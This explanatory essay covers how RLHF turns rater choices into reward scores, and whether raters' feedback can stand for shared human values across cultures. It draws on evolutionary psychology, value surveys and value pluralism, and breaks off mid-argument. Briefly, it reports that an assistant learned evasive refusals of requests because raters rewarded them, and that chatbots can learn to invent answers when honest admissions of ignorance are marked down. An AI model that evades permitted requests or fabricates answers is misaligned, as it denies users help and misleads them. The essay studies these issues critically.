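# Learning human values from human feedback across culture, gender and power

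## How AI systems learn values from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. For example, someone reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to build a scoring model, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In the broad sense, human feedback means any ratings, comparisons, corrections or comments that people give on an AI system's outputs and that are used to train it. The people who give it are raters, also called annotators or labellers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that nearly all the work on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, used crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms.

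A large share of those papers describe the process as aligning a machine with human values. But raters live in particular countries and hold particular social positions there, and they may judge differently. Whether their choices can reveal human values, and whose, depends on the method's assumptions, some of which are contained in a single line of algebra.

### From a choice to a score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but little tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) illustrates the effect of further training by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the first training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the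 governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

The later training needs some measure of a good answer, and nobody knows how to write one as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round the same difficulty for simulated robots and Atari games. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better behaviour, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of such choices was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method is appealing because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform or define one. Likewise, someone who could not write an ideal answer to a question may still know which of two answers is better.

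In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. Much of the later work follows the outline of their four-step procedure.

1. Some 40 contractors write good answers to prompts (a prompt is the text that a user types in), and the developers train GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
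2. The model produces between four and nine answers to one prompt, and a rater ranks them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. This step covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to read a prompt and an answer and give out a single number, higher for the answers that raters preferred.
4. The first model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its scores rise. A penalty holds it near its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers somewhat like those it has already seen.

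In step 4, the reward model takes the place of the raters, so whatever it has learned or missed about their judgements carries over into the finished system.

The link between a choice and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B to the same prompt. Then:

P(rater chooses A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

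The second form is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings.

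In training, developers work backwards from the raters' choices to the scores that make those choices most probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all comparisons as low as possible.

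The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 73%, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of their contractors' own demonstrations. The score depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the rater, so the standard method fits one score function to everybody's choices. This is pooling, which treats the feedback of all raters as evidence about one common set of preferences. A gap of 1 could come from one person who wavers and picks A 73 times in 100, or from a hundred people of whom 73 always pick A and 27 always pick B. The fitted scores would be the same in both cases, which is a serious loss of information when raters disagree on principle.

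The formula leaves out some of a rater's responses. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They counted "equally good" as an even split and dropped the pairs that were marked impossible to compare. They also assumed that every contractor answered at random one time in ten. According to Kirk and colleagues, most later studies gave raters no way to reject both answers.

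Some evidence supports pooling raters' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters whose choices they had learned from. This small drop suggests that one rater can stand in for another fairly well. But all the raters had passed the same screening test, which rewarded sensitivity to certain harms, and more than 96% of the material was in English, so the check covers only a narrow range of people. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have matched "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values more broadly.

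### Feedback, preference, value and moral judgement

Writers on this subject use "preference" and "value" loosely. Kirk and colleagues found papers in which "preference" meant usefulness, stylistic taste or a principle of conduct, and others in which "value" meant acceptable social behaviour or avoiding harm. Four things need separate names. Feedback is what the rater enters on the screen. A preference is a person's choice of one option over another, stated or shown in behaviour. A value is something a person considers important and would give as a reason for a choice, such as honesty or loyalty, and a given preference may or may not reflect it. A moral judgement is a conclusion about what someone ought to do, reached after weighing the relevant considerations.

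*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be a fair guide to what would please them but a poor guide to what they would think right after considering the stories' authors and the law.

A rater's feedback can differ from her preference, her values and her moral judgement. For example, a prompt asks for the full text of a recent story. Answer A reproduces it at great length, while answer B declines, gives a short synopsis and tells the reader where to buy the book. The rater marks B as better because A breaks the word limit in her guidelines. As a user, she would prefer A, since she would like to read the story tonight for free. Her values conflict, because she cares that writers earn a living and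 also that people without money can read. After weighing these, she judges that a company's system ought not to copy the story without consent. Her feedback agrees with this moral judgement only by accident, goes against her preference and records neither value. If the story had been short enough to fit the limit, she would have marked A as better, but her moral judgement would have been the same.

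The reward model receives only "B over A". From that comparison it might learn to favor brevity or respect for copyright. A system that has learned to favor brevity will cut short an old story that anyone may legally copy, and will reproduce a short poem by a living author. More comparisons that vary length and copyright separately would resolve this ambiguity, but even unlimited comparisons can be consistent with more than one set of values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the general criticism that a preference ordering, such as A above B and B above C, does not record why anyone holds it.

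Feedback can also differ from what raters value when no ethical dilemma is involved. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that raters comparing answers to a scientific question may favour a concise, simple answer over an adequate one, though the same raters might well say they care about accuracy. A chatbot can learn to invent answers if raters mark down honest admissions of ignorance.

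Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference as the goal of training, but their account gives defenders of the method a good reply to much of this criticism. They argue that raters usually judge whether an output meets a standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want. A dog show judge can likewise place a breed first without wanting to own one. On this view, the rater with the word limit did her job correctly, and nobody needs to recover her private values.

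Feedback depends on the guidelines somebody writes for raters and on how the raters interpret words like "harmful". Kirk and colleagues argue that people widely accept "helpful, honest and harmless" mainly because it is abstract, and that they understand the words differently. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training data when helping the user conflicted with avoiding harm. In the final evaluations they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers "really care about". The raters' values presumably did not change between the two tasks, but their feedback did. So a choice is evidence about a value only together with the question that prompted it and some account of how the rater understood that question.

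### What human raters do now

Three developments since 2022 have altered the part that raters play, though they have not removed it.

The first simplifies the mathematics. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They rearranged the equations so that the score comes from the language model's own probabilities. An answer scores high if the trained model is more likely to produce it than the starting model was. Training raises the probability of the answers that raters preferred and lowers that of the ones they rejected. The comparisons still come from people, and the same logistic formula links them to the hidden score. Direct preference optimisation therefore makes training more stable and less computationally demanding, but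 it doesn't resolve any of the questions about the raters.

Using feedback from AI systems is a larger change. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. A model first criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and in a second stage chose the better of two answers according to a principle. The reward model was trained on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness. Part of the motive was that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the earlier assistant had learned to evade. In tests, crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm, although their instructions told them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless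 answers.

Fewer people's judgements shape a system trained on written principles, so each person's judgement has more influence. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and say that a wider set of stakeholders should revise them. Human raters also still influence the system, because the model that interpreted the principles had learned to be helpful from human feedback.

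*Full-Stack Alignment* groups Anthropic's constitution with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, as attempts to state values in words instead of inferring them from choices. Outsiders can read written principles and object to them, which they can hardly do with tens of thousands of private comparisons. The principles still need interpreting, and the interpreter may be a model or a rater.

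By September 2026 Lambert was describing RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence. Developers first teach a model the format of instructions and answers. They then train it on preferences, mostly using RLHF and related methods, and this largely determines style and other qualities that are hard to measure. The newest kind of training rewards answers that a computer can verify, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind still call RLHF "arguably the most common approach" to alignment. They also expect personal assistants with memory to keep adjusting to each user, which would make users a continuing source of feedback alongside paid raters.

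The exact mix at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to establish because, as Lambert notes, leading research often stays inside large companies. The recipes that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 show how each company worked then, but they are weak evidence of how either works in 2026. The division of labour that Lambert describes matters for values because automatic checking can take over only where an answer is verifiably right or wrong. Questions of tone, tact, offence, fairness and harm are still left to preferences and principles, and these are the questions on which people of different cultures, genders and social positions are most likely to disagree.

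### The argument in five premises

The formula alone does not show that feedback teaches a system human values rather than some raters' interpretations of some guidelines. That claim also depends on five premises, each of which corresponds to part of the method. The first and last premises partly trade off, because the more values people share, the less there is to reconcile.

1. People share enough values for some to stand for others. Otherwise the choices of 40 contractors are evidence about 40 contractors.
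2. A single score can hold those values. The reward model gives each answer one number, whatever mixture of honesty, kindness and usefulness lies behind it.
3. Answers reveal values in the same way in every group. One formula, with one allowance for error, converts every rater's choices into scores.
4. Social position does not distort the answers. Developers take a choice at face value, whoever made it and whoever was paying.
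5. Developers can combine or represent differing values without erasing some of them. The training commonly ends in one system, which then has to answer everybody.

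## The assumption of a shared human nature

A system can learn human values from a few raters' choices, and not just the raters' own values, only if other people would judge much as the raters do. A common reason for expecting this is the claim that humans share a nature, with enough psychology in common for their basic values to be the same or to converge. The fullest defence of this claim comes from evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind as a product of natural selection, and from writers on AI who build on that field. Their argument has three steps.

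1. Complex mental machinery must be common to the whole species.
2. Human values come from that machinery.
3. So people's basic values are the same, or would converge if people knew more and thought for longer.

Biology gives good support to the claim that humans share biological machinery. The inference from shared machinery to shared values is much weaker, and training on a few people's choices depends on it.

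### Why complex machinery is common to the species

Natural selection builds a complex organ gene by gene, and a new gene spreads only if it helps the individuals that carry it. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) used a small calculation to show that if one gene depends on another, it can spread only once the other is common. Suppose a mechanism needs six genes, and each occurs independently in 10% of a population. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million, so the genes bring almost no advantage and do not spread. By the time dozens of genes work together, practically every member of the species therefore has all of them. Individuals still differ in smaller ways, just as birds all have wings but some have smoother feathers than others.

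Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, had already worked out the biology in more detail. They explain how there can be one human nature even though almost every person has a unique combination of genes. Sexual reproduction shuffles two parents' genes in every child. If the genes for a complex mechanism differed substantially from person to person, the shuffling would break the mechanism in each generation, much as a car engine stops if someone swaps in a part from a different design. Stomachs vary in size and shape but share the same basic plan, and Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of the mind. Genetic differences between people mostly adjust the size or strength of a component without changing the design.

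Tooby and Cosmides attribute most human genetic variety to disease. Parasites breed so fast that they can adapt to one host's body chemistry within the host's lifetime, but they have to adapt again to a child with different proteins. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house cannot eat the other two, but all three have the same rooms.

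Both accounts make one exception, for sex. Males and females can differ in design because neither sex ever replaces the other. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* allows for different emotional makeups in men and women, but only where selection pushed the sexes in opposite directions.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised two good objections in the comments. Some genes are useful only while they are rare, so they persist at moderate frequencies without taking over, as some genes for disease resistance do. A gene can also spread when only 20% of the population has the gene it depends on, since this makes selection for it five times weaker but doesn't eliminate it. These points count against the word "necessarily" in the essay's claim that complex adaptations are necessarily universal. They allow for some lasting variety in temperament, but nobody in the exchange gave an example of two groups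 of people whose minds are built differently.

The concession that genes adjust the strength of shared motives matters more. According to *The heterogeneity of human value types*, an essay from 2022, every value that behaviour geneticists have studied is partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences explain some of the variation between people within a culture. This is consistent with a shared human psychology in which the strength of each motive varies. But suppose two brothers both care about loyalty and fairness, and one feels loyalty twice as strongly. A biologist could rightly say that they share a psychology. If their employer cheats a customer, though, the more loyal brother may keep quiet while the other reports it, and most people would say that the brothers have different values.

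### From shared machinery to shared values

Upbringing can make people differ further without any genetic difference. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology, the set of evolved mechanisms, from manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour those mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. They claim universality only for innate psychology. Diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, but it cannot turn her into another species. Similarly, one human nature can produce different adults in different surroundings, within limits.

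They give a human example in discussing the idea that girls learn gender-appropriate behaviour by watching their parents. They point out that this would require quite elaborate innate machinery. A girl would need some mechanism that tracks how often each parent does things and leads her to copy what her mother does more often than her father. If mothers ran the market stalls and fathers minded the children in one society, and the reverse were true in another, two girls with identical machinery would grow up with opposite ideas of what a woman ought to do. Both would be expressing human nature, but a rater from one society would be a poor stand-in for a rater from the other.

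Lists of human universals do not close this gap. The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled the best-known list, which has over a hundred traits found in every culture studied, according to LessWrong's *human universal*. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* mentions several, including telling stories, making promises, holding marriage rituals and feeling sexual jealousy. Most of these are capacities or practices rather than values. Every society may have marriage, but societies disagree over who can marry whom, how many spouses a person can have and whether parents should choose them.

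Some of the universals are also less secure than they looked in 2008. Yudkowsky's essay relies on the claim that people everywhere show basic emotions with the same facial expressions. In *The Fear Gasping Face as a Threat Display in a Melanesian Society* (2016), Crivelli, Russell and colleagues showed photographs of faces to Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea. The islanders tended to see the wide-eyed, gasping face as angry or threatening, while Western respondents usually see it as frightened.

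Yudkowsky was comparing people with the whole range of possible minds, including artificial ones, and by that standard people are nearly identical. One reader replied that people still vary enormously from a human point of view, and that what everyone shares cannot settle an argument between two people, since both already have it. This reply applies well to raters. A developer can infer from shared human nature that raters will not want a chatbot to poison its users, but that is much less help when two raters disagree about whether the chatbot should advise a woman to obey her father.

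People disagree about how much of a person's values evolution specifies. In an online exchange titled *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?*, one participant argues that values are mainly products of simple learning processes rather than something like detailed, genetically determined machinery. If so, people share a way of acquiring values but may share few of the values themselves. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, argue that research on values has neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them, so the dispute is unlikely to be settled soon.

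Dearnaley (2025) grants much of this but tries to keep the evolutionary argument. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* suggests defining human values, for AI alignment, as the evolved adaptations that shape people's preferences about outcomes. These include compromises, such as a sense of fairness, that allow groups to cooperate. What humans value would then be a scientific question for an AI system to investigate instead of a philosophical one.

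Dearnaley says that the shared part gives only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. For example, shared intuitions may place both A and B above C without ranking A against B. Someone who ranks them A, B, C and someone who ranks them B, A, C are then equally faithful to human nature. Human extinction is a clear example of C. The balance between individual freedom and group cohesion is like the choice between A and B, and Dearnaley expects societies in different circumstances to strike it differently.

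In the comments he suggests that if people who grow up in dangerous times consistently put more weight on cohesion, that tendency might be an adaptation. His definition would then include a rule to value cohesion more in times of danger. Two people could share this rule and still disagree about every policy it applies to. A system that had learned the rule would need to know each person's circumstances to infer what that person valued. This is probably the best version of the claim that human nature is shared, but it no longer supports using one group's answers in place of another's.

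A commenter also objected that evolved values include dominance and loyalty to one's tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley extends the evolved norm of fairness within a group to the whole species, arguing that global trade has made humanity one society. That extension looks more like a moral decision than a biological finding. He also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test. Even a value that everyone has inherited might not be worth keeping. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that challenge values by appealing to their evolutionary origins.

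### Would people converge if they reflected?

A defender of this assumption can accept that people's present values differ and still attribute the differences to ignorance, haste and bad luck. Yudkowsky (2004) built on this possibility in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposing that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, should carry out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer.

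Yudkowsky illustrates extrapolation with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to character. Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred outgrew the hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier wish. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as something Fred wants on reflection.

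For a whole population, the system acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement counts for more when people care strongly and do not contradict themselves, so a muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might give way to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. Where people's wishes diverge, the system should leave the options open. In a remark that Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the system should act only on the extrapolated wishes that cohere, not that those wishes must cohere.

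So the proposal needs some convergence, but it is unclear how much there would be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, suggests that nearly everyone would probably want not to be turned into paperclips, but that people might never agree about pizza toppings, however long they reflected. Most questions that divide raters lie somewhere between these two. The same account calls it unlikely that all humans embody the same implicit moral questions.

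Yudkowsky also admitted that he had little evidence. He worried that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to be kind on reflection, and that the other 80% might then vote to exclude them. He thought it more likely that most people wish to be better than they are, because that wish seemed culturally universal to him, but he called the basis for this view intuition and "worthless reasoning". A later essay, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, extends this optimism to Putin, who its author thinks has done terrible things, but this too is a guess.

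The proposal is also hard to refute. According to the Arbital account, if extrapolation produced no agreement anywhere, the method of extrapolation was probably poorly chosen. That may be sensible engineering, but it means that a failure to converge would never count as evidence against the idea that people converge.

Dearnaley mentions a report that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, but the paper supports a narrower claim. Within two days, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a starting procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a good world to live in. He kept the procedure and demoted some of his rules about agreement to the description.

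Professional philosophers provide a rough test of whether careful reflection leads people to the same values, because they spend their careers weighing moral arguments. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey in which roughly a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards each of the main theories of ethics: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. A defender can correctly reply that philosophers know far less and think far more slowly than the idealised people in the proposal, but then no feasible experiment could provide evidence for or against the claim.

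People might come to share the same values if they had more facts, more time to reflect and more contact with one another, but ordinary feedback provides none of these conditions. A rater who compares two chatbot answers brings the information, mood and upbringing she happens to have. If people would converge under better conditions, that would be a reason to give raters those conditions, but it cannot justify treating their present choices as a sample of what everybody would conclude.

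### What people share, and how they rank it

Several large studies measure how much people's present values agree. Those that ask more specific questions find less agreement.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. They found 962 judgements, and in 961 people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

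This is impressive evidence for a common list. The sources are Western anthropologists' accounts, which may describe foreign moral ideas in familiar terms, though anthropologists have usually been quick to report strange customs. The study could not show how societies rank the seven goods when they conflict. A society that puts deference above fairness and one that does the opposite would both count as confirming the theory.

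Shalom Schwartz's surveys measure how people rank values. Participants rate more than fifty values, such as equality, social power and respect for tradition, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for a value they oppose to 7 for one of supreme importance. Schwartz groups the answers into ten basic values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations with samples of schoolteachers from 56 nations and college students from 54. They found much the same order nearly everywhere. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked highest. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism ranked in the middle, and stimulation, tradition and power ranked lowest. In 83% of the teacher and student samples, the order had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the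 general order, where 1 means identical.

These results are the strongest evidence for shared human values, and they rule out the idea that cultures rank values arbitrarily. But a correlation of 0.80 still allows large differences. If the correlation is computed on ranks, a society could move conformity from fifth place to first, drop benevolence from first to fifth, keep everything else the same and still score 0.81. Teachers and students also have more schooling than most people, and this shared background may make nations look more alike than they are. The figures are also averages. *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found that most of the variation lay between individuals within a country and relatively little between countries. That finding is evidence against treating each country as morally uniform, but it does not help a developer who wants a few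 raters to represent everyone, because two raters from the same country may also disagree.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors to their website a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should spare. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones.

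The strength of these preferences varied widely. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (mainly Latin America, along with France and some territories it has influenced). People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young. People in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for the young and for people of high status, and a weaker one for humans over pets. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality also favoured people of high status more strongly.

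So people mostly agreed about the direction of each preference but disagreed about its size, which determines the choice when preferences conflict. If a car can save either one child or two pensioners, people who all prefer saving more lives and saving the young can still choose differently, depending on how strongly they favor the young.

The study's visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and college-educated, so the results do not represent whole countries. The study also forced them to choose between two groups. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, let people choose to treat the groups equally, and most did so for characteristics such as sex and status. Some of the preferences reported in the first study may therefore be answers that people gave only because the site allowed no others. Raters who must mark one of two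 chatbot answers as better may likewise report preferences they do not have.

Much of psychology's evidence about human nature also comes from a narrow part of the species. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) reviews comparative studies from many areas of psychology. It cites an analysis of leading journals in which 96% of the people sampled lived in Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. Henrich and his colleagues call these samples WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They found that WEIRD people were often unusual compared with everyone else, including on tests of perception and reasoning that researchers had assumed culture did not affect.

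One of their examples is fairness, which Curry and his co-authors found to be a shared value. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Western students typically offer 40 to 50% and often reject low offers. In 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who almost never rejected an offer, to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia. In two societies in New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. A model trained on one group's idea of a fair division would wrongly predict what other groups consider fair, even if everyone approves of dividing things fairly.

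### Shared nature as a statistical assumption

Developers can build the assumption of a shared human nature into an AI system without believing any of these theories, through the way they combine data. Suppose a developer wants to estimate, on a numerical scale, how much deference to elders the members of some group would like a chatbot to show. The developer has answers from that group and from many others, and must decide how much the estimate should rely on the group's own answers.

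The standard statistical solution is partial pooling, which takes a weighted average:

estimate = w × (average of the group's own answers) + (1 − w) × (common mean of all groups)

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

Here t is the spread between groups, or how far their true averages typically lie from the common mean, s is the noise, or how much single answers vary within a group, and n is the number of answers from the group. The term s²/n measures how unreliable the average of the group's answers is, and it shrinks as n grows. The common mean and the spread form the prior, which is what the learner assumes about a group before seeing its answers. A small t amounts to assuming that people everywhere are much alike.

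With t = 0.5 and s = 1, four answers from the group give w = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, so the group's own answers and the common mean count equally. A hundred answers give w = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96. The table compares these weights with those of a learner that assumes groups differ much less (t = 0.1).

| Answers from the group | Weight on its own answers, t = 0.5 | Weight on its own answers, t = 0.1 |
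|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Borrowing from other groups in this way reduces the average error when the prior is right. With four answers, a group's own average has an expected squared error of 0.25. Pulling it halfway to the common mean cuts that to 0.125, averaged over all groups. But a group whose true average lies more than about 0.87 from the common mean gets a less accurate estimate, on average, than its own answers would give. If the groups follow a bell curve, that is about one group in twelve. For a group whose true average is 1 above the mean, the expected squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.31, and the estimate averages 0.5 above the mean, half the true difference. With a hundred answers, the same group's estimate averages 0.96 above the mean, and the extra error is negligible.

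A wrong prior therefore distorts the estimates most for groups with few answers. Suppose groups really differ with t = 0.5 but the learner assumes t = 0.1. The estimate for a group with four answers is then 96% other people's opinion, and with a hundred answers it is still 50%. Sampling a group thinly also shifts the common mean toward the other groups. If 90% of all answers come from a group whose true average is 0, and 10% from a group whose true average is 1, the pooled mean is 0.1. A learner that treats this as the human average has mostly learned what the larger group thinks.

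The standard reward model makes the extreme assumption by using a single score function for everybody, which in effect sets t to zero. A group's answers then get no separate weight, however many it gives, and affect the result only through the group's share of the pool.

The cross-national studies suggest that no single value of t is right for every question. Groups differ little over whether to save more lives, and much more over how strongly to favour the young or the well-off. A learner could estimate t separately for each question, relying heavily on the common mean for the first kind and much less for the second. It would need answers from enough groups to measure the spread, and a record of each rater's group.

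## Value pluralism and the single score

A learner that estimated each group's opinions separately would still give each answer one number per group. That works if a person's values fit on a single scale, but many philosophers think that even one thoughtful person's values don't.

### Several values and no single ranking

Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. Monism is the rival view that there is one ultimate value, such as happiness, and that everything else matters only because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains that monism is simpler but may miss much of what ethical life is like, while pluralists have to explain how people can compare values that have nothing deeper in common. Monism dominated most of the history of philosophy, but Blum, a philosopher who has surveyed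 the dispute, names only a few contemporary defenders.

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin did most to make pluralism well known. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) begins with the idea that if people agreed about the ends of life, only technical questions about means would remain, which experts or machines could settle. Berlin thought people would go on disagreeing, partly because the ends themselves conflict. Liberty and equality are both worth having, but a society sometimes has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

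Critics often mistake value pluralism for moral relativism, the view that a moral judgement is true or false only by the standards of some person or society. Berlin denies being a relativist in a passage that Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007) reproduces. He refuses to treat a choice between kindness and concentration camps like a choice between coffee with and without milk. He also thinks that a person can pursue only a finite number of values, perhaps 26 or 74 or 122, while remaining recognisably human. If a rater rewards a chatbot for cruelty and her society approves of cruelty, a relativist must count her as right by the only standards that apply. A pluralist can say that she is wrong but still allow that two raters who rank mercy and justice differently may both be reasonable.

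Disagreement between groups is simply a fact about who believes what. Surveys that find it do not show that pluralism is true, since a monist can accept that groups disagree, and they may disagree only because one group has its facts wrong. Pluralism could also be true without any disagreement. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, imagines that all experts in ethics agree about which values matter and also agree that no exact set of weights for them is correct. These experts would still all find some choices hard. Recruiting a wider range of raters does not solve this problem, because it can arise within one person who cares about both honesty and kindness but finds no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

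In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls used the phrase "reasonable pluralism" for the fact that citizens of free societies who reason honestly and carefully will still arrive at different religions and moral outlooks. He took no side on whether there is more than one fundamental value. A believer who puts obedience to God above everything and a strict utilitarian can both be reasonable citizens in his sense, though neither is a pluralist in Berlin's. Rawls asked how such people could live under common rules. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks the related question of which principles for AI they could all endorse as fair.

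### What one number can hold

A single score does not require monism, since it can combine several values. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to tell his dying father that the family business has failed. Answer A advises him to tell the truth, and answer B advises him to spare his father. Developers rate each answer out of ten for candour and for kindness, and average the two ratings to get the reward. If A gets 8 for candour and 3 for kindness, and B gets 4 and 7, both get a reward of 5.5.

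Developers who combine ratings for candour and kindness into a single score make two assumptions. The first, which decision theorists call completeness, is that for any two answers, either one is better or they are exactly equal. The second is that a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another, here at a rate of one point of candour for one point of kindness.

The assumption about trade-offs is easier to avoid. A developer could give candour so much weight that no amount of kindness ever outweighed it. Some moral ideas seem to call for such a weight. Gabriel points out that philosophers often treat rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would result. He expects systems that maximise a reward to fit theories that judge acts by their results more easily than theories built on rights. With an ordinary weighted sum, an answer that gives out a stranger's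 home address could still earn a high reward if it were helpful enough. An overwhelming weight on privacy prevents this, but then a trivial gain in privacy outweighs life-saving information. Either way, the score still ranks every pair of answers, so completeness remains.

The usual counterexample to completeness is a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described. During the Second World War he had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother, and he found neither option better. A natural reply is that the options must then be equal. The small-improvement test, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made central to his account of the subject, shows why they may not be:

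1. The student prefers neither fighting (F) nor staying (S).
2. Improve the first option slightly, so that he would do a little more good in the fight. Call this F+. He prefers F+ to F.
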